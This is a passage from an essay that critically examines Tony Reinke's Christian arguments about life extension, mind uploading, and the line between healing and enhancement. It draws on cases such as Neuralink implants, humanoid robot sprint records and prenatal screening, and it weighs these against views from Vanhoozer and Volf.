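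Reinke needs to distinguish resurrection from uploading by the kind of life each offers, because both promise life of the same length. The New Testament does describe a different kind of life. The risen Jesus eats fish and tells his disciples to touch him, so the body and its senses remain, and people live with God and without sin. On this account, marriage ends because it has served its purpose, whereas the uploader leaves the body behind as a nuisance. This answer is coherent, but Radner's remark about death does not provide it.

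### An enemy that makes living possible

Reinke denies Kurzweil's charge of rationalizing death. "We hate death," he writes, citing 1 Corinthians 15:26, where Paul calls it the last enemy. In the book he says that medicine may postpone death or numb its sting, but "Christ alone defeated death". He rejects the idea that death is a "technical glitch". Chiodo (2026), in *Technology defeating death*, describes the outlook he rejects, in which researchers stop treating ageing and death as metaphysical issues and start treating them as engineering problems.

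Kurzweil's forecast for 2032 doesn't contradict Paul. Even if doctors could stop people dying of old age, people would still die of other causes. A Christian could believe both that medicine will cure ageing and that only Christ will abolish death.

The article runs into trouble at the end, where Reinke, after telling death to go to hell, calls it the dark reality "which makes our living possible". This is an excellent example of what Kurzweil is complaining about.

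Honouring death and condemning it seem to be ideas from different sources, and it is difficult to do both. Paul calls death an enemy. Radner, according to Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?*, thinks wisdom comes from honouring the limits of created life, including ageing and death. According to the same article, the biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton holds that God created people mortal and that the death in Genesis 3 is the loss of abundant life.

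Reinke's best reply is to separate death from finitude. In Holy Post's *Should Christians Seek Eternal Life Through Technology?*, a speaker argues that death results from the fall but that limits are good and belong to being a creature. People live in one place at a time and need food and each other, and they would need these limits even if nobody died. In a fallen world, death forces them to notice their limits. Psalm 90 asks God to teach people to number their days so that they become wise. Reinke believes that God turned the cross to good, so he can say that death does people some good without being a good thing, just as a war can make a medic brave.

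This supports only a weaker claim than the one Reinke makes. Death may help people live wisely, but it can't be what makes living possible, because he expects the resurrected to live without it.

The reply also leaves him with a question about medicine, because if death is an enemy, people who fight it appear to be on the right side. Micah Redding of the Christian Transhumanist Association tells Christianity Today that if people lost lifespan through their violence, "that's something we can regain through Christ". The Holy Post speaker is happy for doctors to treat cancer but thinks Christians should wait for God to deal with death itself. A drug against ageing falls somewhere between treating a disease and ending death.

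### Four ways to live longer

Reinke's arguments apply very unevenly to thirty more healthy years for a healthy woman of seventy, a body that never ages, mind uploading and the resurrection of the body.

| | A person is soul and body | Endless life is a trap | Death gives urgency | Only Christ defeats death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty extra healthy years | No objection, since she keeps her body | No, because she will still die | Hardly affected | No conflict, since medicine only postpones death |
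| Indefinite biological life | No objection | Weak if she can stop treatment | Some force, though an accident could kill her | A problem only if she expects never to die |
| Upload | Strong if a person needs a soul or living flesh | Strong if other people control the machine | Strong if backups keep her safe | A problem if she expects the upload to save her |
| Resurrection | No objection, since God raises her body | No exit, but the world is no longer fallen | She no longer has death to hurry her | This is the victory Reinke means |

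Extending life by thirty years is the least speculative of the technological options, and Reinke has almost no objection to it. In the book, he contemplates living another century and doesn't object to that either.

Indefinite biological life is harder for Reinke to criticize than mind uploading. A woman who extended her life this way would keep her body, so the charge of Gnosticism fails, and she could choose when to die. He could still object that she would be prolonging life in a fallen world, but he would then have to explain how long is too long, since he does not object to living a century. His warning about the Gospel of Technology would apply only if she expected the treatment to bring her salvation.

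### Blaming transhumanism for social change

Reinke thinks the transhumanist view of the body is already doing harm. In the Desiring God article, he writes that life without death leads to "violence against the body today", and his examples are gender transition, plunging birth rates, male body hatred and isolation through digital media. In the 2023 interview, he says "Transgenderism comes out of that transhumanism". He gives no evidence for either statement.

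Nobody yet lives without death, so he must mean that the hope of doing so, or the low view of the body that goes with it, causes these things. To support that, he would need to show that people with this view are more likely to transition, or have fewer children, than similar people without it.

The dates are a problem for Reinke's argument. French birth rates were falling in the nineteenth century, and surgeons were performing gender operations decades before Kurzweil published his first book. Demographers usually explain smaller families by contraception, women's education and the survival of more children. Many people who transition go through years of hormones and sometimes surgery because it matters so much to them what body they have, which suggests they don't think of the body as baggage.

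Isolation through digital media is his most plausible example, because people can spend whole evenings online with no one else in the room. But a teenager alone with a phone may just be shy or bored, and is probably not acting on the ideas of transhumanists like Ray Kurzweil.

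## Healing the body and enhancing it

Uploading would leave the body behind, but most of the technology companies are now developing would change the body. For these cases Reinke borrows the American theologian Kevin Vanhoozer's distinction between healing and enhancing. *Technological Progress Must Honor God's Design for Our Bodies*, Crossway's extract from the book, quotes Vanhoozer as saying that healing aims to correct a biological or biochemical defect, while to enhance is "to improve normal function, to go beyond the natural".

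Reinke is comfortable with healing, even when it involves brain surgery. He expects implants may help people with strokes, seizures, blindness, deafness or paralysis, and perhaps people with depression or addictions. He says the "ethics get sketchier" when the recipient is healthy.

Reinke's main example is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. Musk complained in 2020 that ideas take a lot of work to put into words and that words convey them slowly. He suggested that implants could send thoughts directly from one brain to another, which he called "non-linguistic consensual telepathy". Reinke says the idea comes from Filostrato, a scientist in *That Hideous Strength*. But he adds in a footnote that the Holy Spirit also communicates without words, so he can't be objecting to the lack of words itself.

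He also wonders whether genetically modified athletes will follow the ones who took steroids. He leaves open whether genetic modification would end sport or make it more exciting, as he says steroids did with baseball.

Reinke never quite says that enhancement is wrong, and he allows that people may modify their bodies in ways that are "helpful and necessary". He warns that "supernatural enhancements bear supernatural consequences", but he comes closest to naming one when he cites Vanhoozer's remark that enhancing the body disenchants the soul. "Supernatural" is also misleading here, because someone who could lift a car would be far stronger than normal but not supernatural.

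### Spectacles, vaccines and muscles

Spectacles let a short-sighted woman see normally without correcting the shape of her eyes. Vanhoozer's definition therefore needs a small change, so that healing includes anything that restores normal function. Spectacles then count as healing, though a pair that gave her sharper sight than anyone has naturally would be an enhancement.

Vaccines are harder to classify because a healthy child has no defect to correct. Vaccination improves on her normal function by enabling her body to fight off a disease that might otherwise have killed her, so it is an enhancement by Vanhoozer's definition. *Enhancing humans or a new creation*, a Christian essay from Cambridge Papers, calls vaccination and contact lenses "trivial" enhancements, which are very useful but raise no deep theological problem. It puts cosmetic surgery and drugs that sharpen a healthy mind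 in a "conventional" category and transhumanist projects in another, but admits that no sharp line separates the categories.

Reinke could reply that preventing disease counts as healing. But then a drug that slowed ageing would also count as healing if it prevented heart disease and dementia.

Ageing also makes normal function hard to define, because weak muscles are normal at eighty. If a treatment gave a man of eighty the strength he had at thirty, it would count as healing when he is compared with his younger self, but as enhancement when he is compared with other men his age. A Christian might prefer to compare him with the body God intended before the fall, but we have no such body to examine.

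The distinction works better for gene editing in younger people. A second Cambridge Papers essay discusses Jennelle Stephenson, who had sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. Doctors removed some of her bone marrow cells, treated them and put them back. The essay calls this healing because her blood now delivers oxygen at average levels. By the same reasoning, an edit that built muscle would heal a boy with a wasting disease but enhance a healthy sprinter. Reinke's footnotes mention the discovery of myostatin, a protein that restrains muscle growth, and blocking it might have either effect.

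So the distinction between healing and enhancement can separate the two patients, even though the technique is the same. It doesn't explain what the sprinter has done wrong. Breaking the rules of his sport would be wrong, but those rules don't apply to a builder who wants a stronger back.

### Brain implants in 2026

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received his implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads into the part of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh used to work a computer with a stick in his mouth. Now he moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

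More than thirty people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, which causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. But as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant remains experimental and does not cure paralysis. It compensates for paralysis as spectacles compensate for poor eyesight.

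China already has an implant on the market. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that regulators approved a system called NEO after a trial with 32 cases. It reads brain signals and uses them to drive an external device that helps a patient move a hand. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that surgeons implanted it in its first commercial patient in July, ten years after a car accident damaged his hand function.

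Treatment for blindness is further behind. Neuralink's Blindsight would send camera images directly to the visual part of the brain, where they would produce spots of light. On 3 December 2026 Musk said the first human operation was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

All of this falls within what Reinke accepts, and none of it is telepathy. Arbaugh's implant detects the movements he intends, which is much simpler than detecting a concept and sending it to someone else.

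Neuralink does want to move from healing to enhancement. Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that the company hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030 and eventually sell to consumers. If an office worker got the same implant as Arbaugh to work faster, her operation would clearly be enhancement under Vanhoozer's distinction, whereas Arbaugh's was healing.

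There is currently also a good secular reason to treat them differently. Brain surgery is risky, and Arbaugh had far more to gain. But that reason will weaken if the surgery becomes safe, and Reinke would then need another. Trevor Sutton, a Lutheran pastor, suggests one in Christianity Today's *Neural Implants* (2024) when he asks what happens if implants divide society into haves and have-nots. The worker's colleagues might have to choose between an operation they don't want and losing their jobs. That would be a serious harm, but it would come from competition at work rather than from going beyond nature, and a law against requiring implants might prevent much of it.

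Arbaugh's case also complicates the distinction between healing and enhancement. Vance says Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, so he wanted to be something new as well as to regain what he had lost. If an update let him control a computer faster than anyone can by hand, his treatment would become an enhancement without a second operation, and it would be strange to ask him to slow it down.

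The line between healing and enhancement also doesn't match Reinke's worry about people treating technology as a saviour. In May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*, Musk used the phrase "Jesus-level technologies" for implants that restore control to paralysed people and sight to the blind. Reinke approves of both uses. An office worker who gets an implant to enhance her abilities, meanwhile, may only expect it to help her finish work sooner.

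### Enhancement as ordinary technology

Vanhoozer's distinction is particularly difficult for Reinke because he defines technology as amplified power. David's sling is an enhancement, since it lets him throw a stone harder than any normal arm could. In the book's first chapter, Reinke says that people's accumulated powers "make us magicians", able to fly at 575 miles an hour and message a thousand people at once. In the Crossway extract, however, he worries that the trajectory of technology is "making our innate powers superhuman".

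Reinke could answer that David can put down his sling, while an implant or an edited gene becomes part of the person. That difference is a good reason for caution about anything hard to remove. But it applies to a paralysed patient's implant as much as to a healthy worker's, so it can't distinguish healing from enhancement.

His remark that he may someday be linked to a superprocessor doesn't fit well either. He puts it next to commercial flights to the moon, in a passage about how exciting the future will be, although it is a prediction and he might have been imagining treatment after a stroke.

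Transhumanists object to the distinction. David Winyard, an engineer critical of them, summarizes their view in *Transhumanism: Christian Destiny or Distraction?* (2020). They think pursuing progress is basic to human nature, so it is natural to look for a scientific solution even to death. If they are right, enhancement doesn't go beyond the natural. People have always tried to overcome their limits, with inventions such as fire, clothes and the wheel.

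Clothes are an awkward example for a Christian critic of enhancement because God provides them in Genesis. He makes Adam and Eve tunics of skin, which are more durable than their fig leaves. *Catholic Perspectives on Human Biotechnological Enhancement* describes this as a "customary enhancement of the body".

Vanhoozer could reply that people naturally want all sorts of things, including revenge, and that by "natural" he means how a body is supposed to work. This answers the argument about progress, but not a second one. Suppose two boys will grow to be five feet tall, one because he lacks growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. The same drug would add the same number of inches to each. Only the first boy has a defect, so his treatment is healing and the other boy's is enhancement, yet they have the same problem and would get the same benefit.

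A doctor might still treat the first boy and send the second home. Sloane (2024), in *Enhancing Medicine?*, asks whether enhancement belongs in medicine and offers a theology of medicine that starts from human vulnerability. Because doctors have limited time, it makes sense for them to put sick people first. That priority concerns what doctors owe their patients, and it doesn't show that the second boy would be doing anything wrong if he got the drug elsewhere.

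### The body as a remarkable design

Reinke is cautious partly because the body already works so well. He says it runs for sixteen hours a day, with a brain that uses less power than a light bulb. He cites an engineer who worked on the Curiosity Mars rover and estimated that a person could have done three years of the rover's experiments in about a week.

Reinke also quotes Kevin Kelly, who says it is "engineeringly impossible" to build a robot superior to people in every respect. Kelly accepts that one machine can run faster than a person and another can jump higher, but he thinks no single machine can do all these things, because engineers have to trade one ability for another. Reinke adds that a robot maid like Rosey in *The Jetsons* is unlikely to do people's laundry soon.

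Robots have improved a great deal since then. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* says that robots also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump. Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) reports that the sprinter's maker also built a robot that cleared 2.88 metres. In April, another company's robot finished a half-marathon nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

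Kelly is still right about trade-offs. Popa says that one company lengthened its robot's legs by ten centimetres before the games, which helps on a track but would probably be a hindrance in a kitchen. Stopping is also a problem. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over with sparks flying from its waist.

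Housework has proved harder for humanoid robots than sprinting. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56 percent of the trials, while a version that had not first learned from the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, adds that a rival firm is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human operator for difficult chores.

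Kelly's claim has held so far, since no robot can yet do everything a person can, but "impossible" is much too strong. The human body has strength, flexibility and low power use, so combining them is physically possible, and engineers are getting closer to it.

Kelly's claim gives Reinke little support because it concerns robots, and a robot's clumsiness is no argument against giving a person stronger muscles. An enhanced person might even combine a machine's power with a human's flexibility. If engineers built a robot that beat people at everything, Reinke still wouldn't conclude that people had become less valuable.

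### Eugenics and Down syndrome

Reinke also argues that every body, however broken, belongs to a fully valuable human being who reflects the Creator. Technologies that devalue the body, he says, "will never honor the Creator". He recalls the Nazis' attempt to isolate a superior race and thinks the same spirit can return in the tech age. His example is prenatal screening for Down syndrome, which he says leads to the "slaughter of countless children".

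The obvious reply is that the Nazi state sterilised and killed people by force, while parents today decide for themselves. They may be thinking about money, their other children or who will look after the child when they die, and most have no interest in improving a race. Whatever one thinks of their decision, that is an important moral difference, and Reinke's word "genocidal" obscures it.

The reply won't satisfy Reinke, because he believes that the unborn child is a person, and the child has not chosen anything. It therefore matters little to him whether a government or a parent decides. The disagreement is about abortion, and someone who doesn't share his view of the foetus has no reason to accept the comparison. He could persuade more people by pointing to social pressure. If nearly all parents in a country ended such pregnancies, a couple who wanted to continue might face disapproval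 from doctors and find little support afterwards, even though no law required them to end the pregnancy.

Screening only provides information. Many babies with Down syndrome have heart defects, and parents who know in advance can choose a hospital with the right surgeons. Reinke thinks almost any technology can be used for good or evil, so he should find this easy to accept.

He also says people with Down syndrome are the happiest on earth. This claim may comfort an anxious parent, but it weakens his case, because a miserable child would have the same worth.

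The example doesn't support the distinction between healing and enhancement either. Abortion after screening neither heals a child nor enhances one. If scientists could remove the effects of the extra chromosome, Vanhoozer would presumably have to call that healing, although some families might find the offer insulting. Respect for disabled people is a good reason to object to some technologies, but those can include technologies that heal as well as ones that enhance.

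Wanting to improve something doesn't always devalue it. A woman who takes singing lessons, for example, doesn't despise her voice. Reinke's argument is stronger if enhancement becomes so common that employers and neighbours start to look down on people without it.

### Volf's alternative

Miroslav Volf, a theologian at Yale, is more relaxed about upgrades. In Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question* (2025), he writes that there is beauty and goodness in being "human and no more", just as there is in being an eagle or a dolphin. He bases this on the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus and so made human life, with all its limits, holy. But he says upgrades "are not excluded", even tools built into the body.

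Volf advises "an abundance of caution". He asks whether a technology helps or hinders people in living like Jesus, who gave up power and served others, rather than whether it heals or enhances. An implant that steadied a healthy surgeon's hands could pass this test, while one that a banker bought to humiliate his rivals would fail.

This seems a better fit for Reinke than Vanhoozer's distinction. In his first chapter, Reinke praises the Good Samaritan, who bandaged a wounded stranger, as an example of love that works through technique. He quotes Wendell Berry, who says real charity requires skills and that people can use any skill charitably or uncharitably. If charitable use is the standard, it should also apply to a healthy person's implant.

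Volf's test is hard to apply because nearly everyone has mixed motives. He also doesn't say how many upgrades someone could have and still be "human and no more". He quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health span or cognition, far above what any human can now reach without new technology. By that definition, an implant that greatly improved the surgeon's memory could make her posthuman, even if she used it only to look after her patients.
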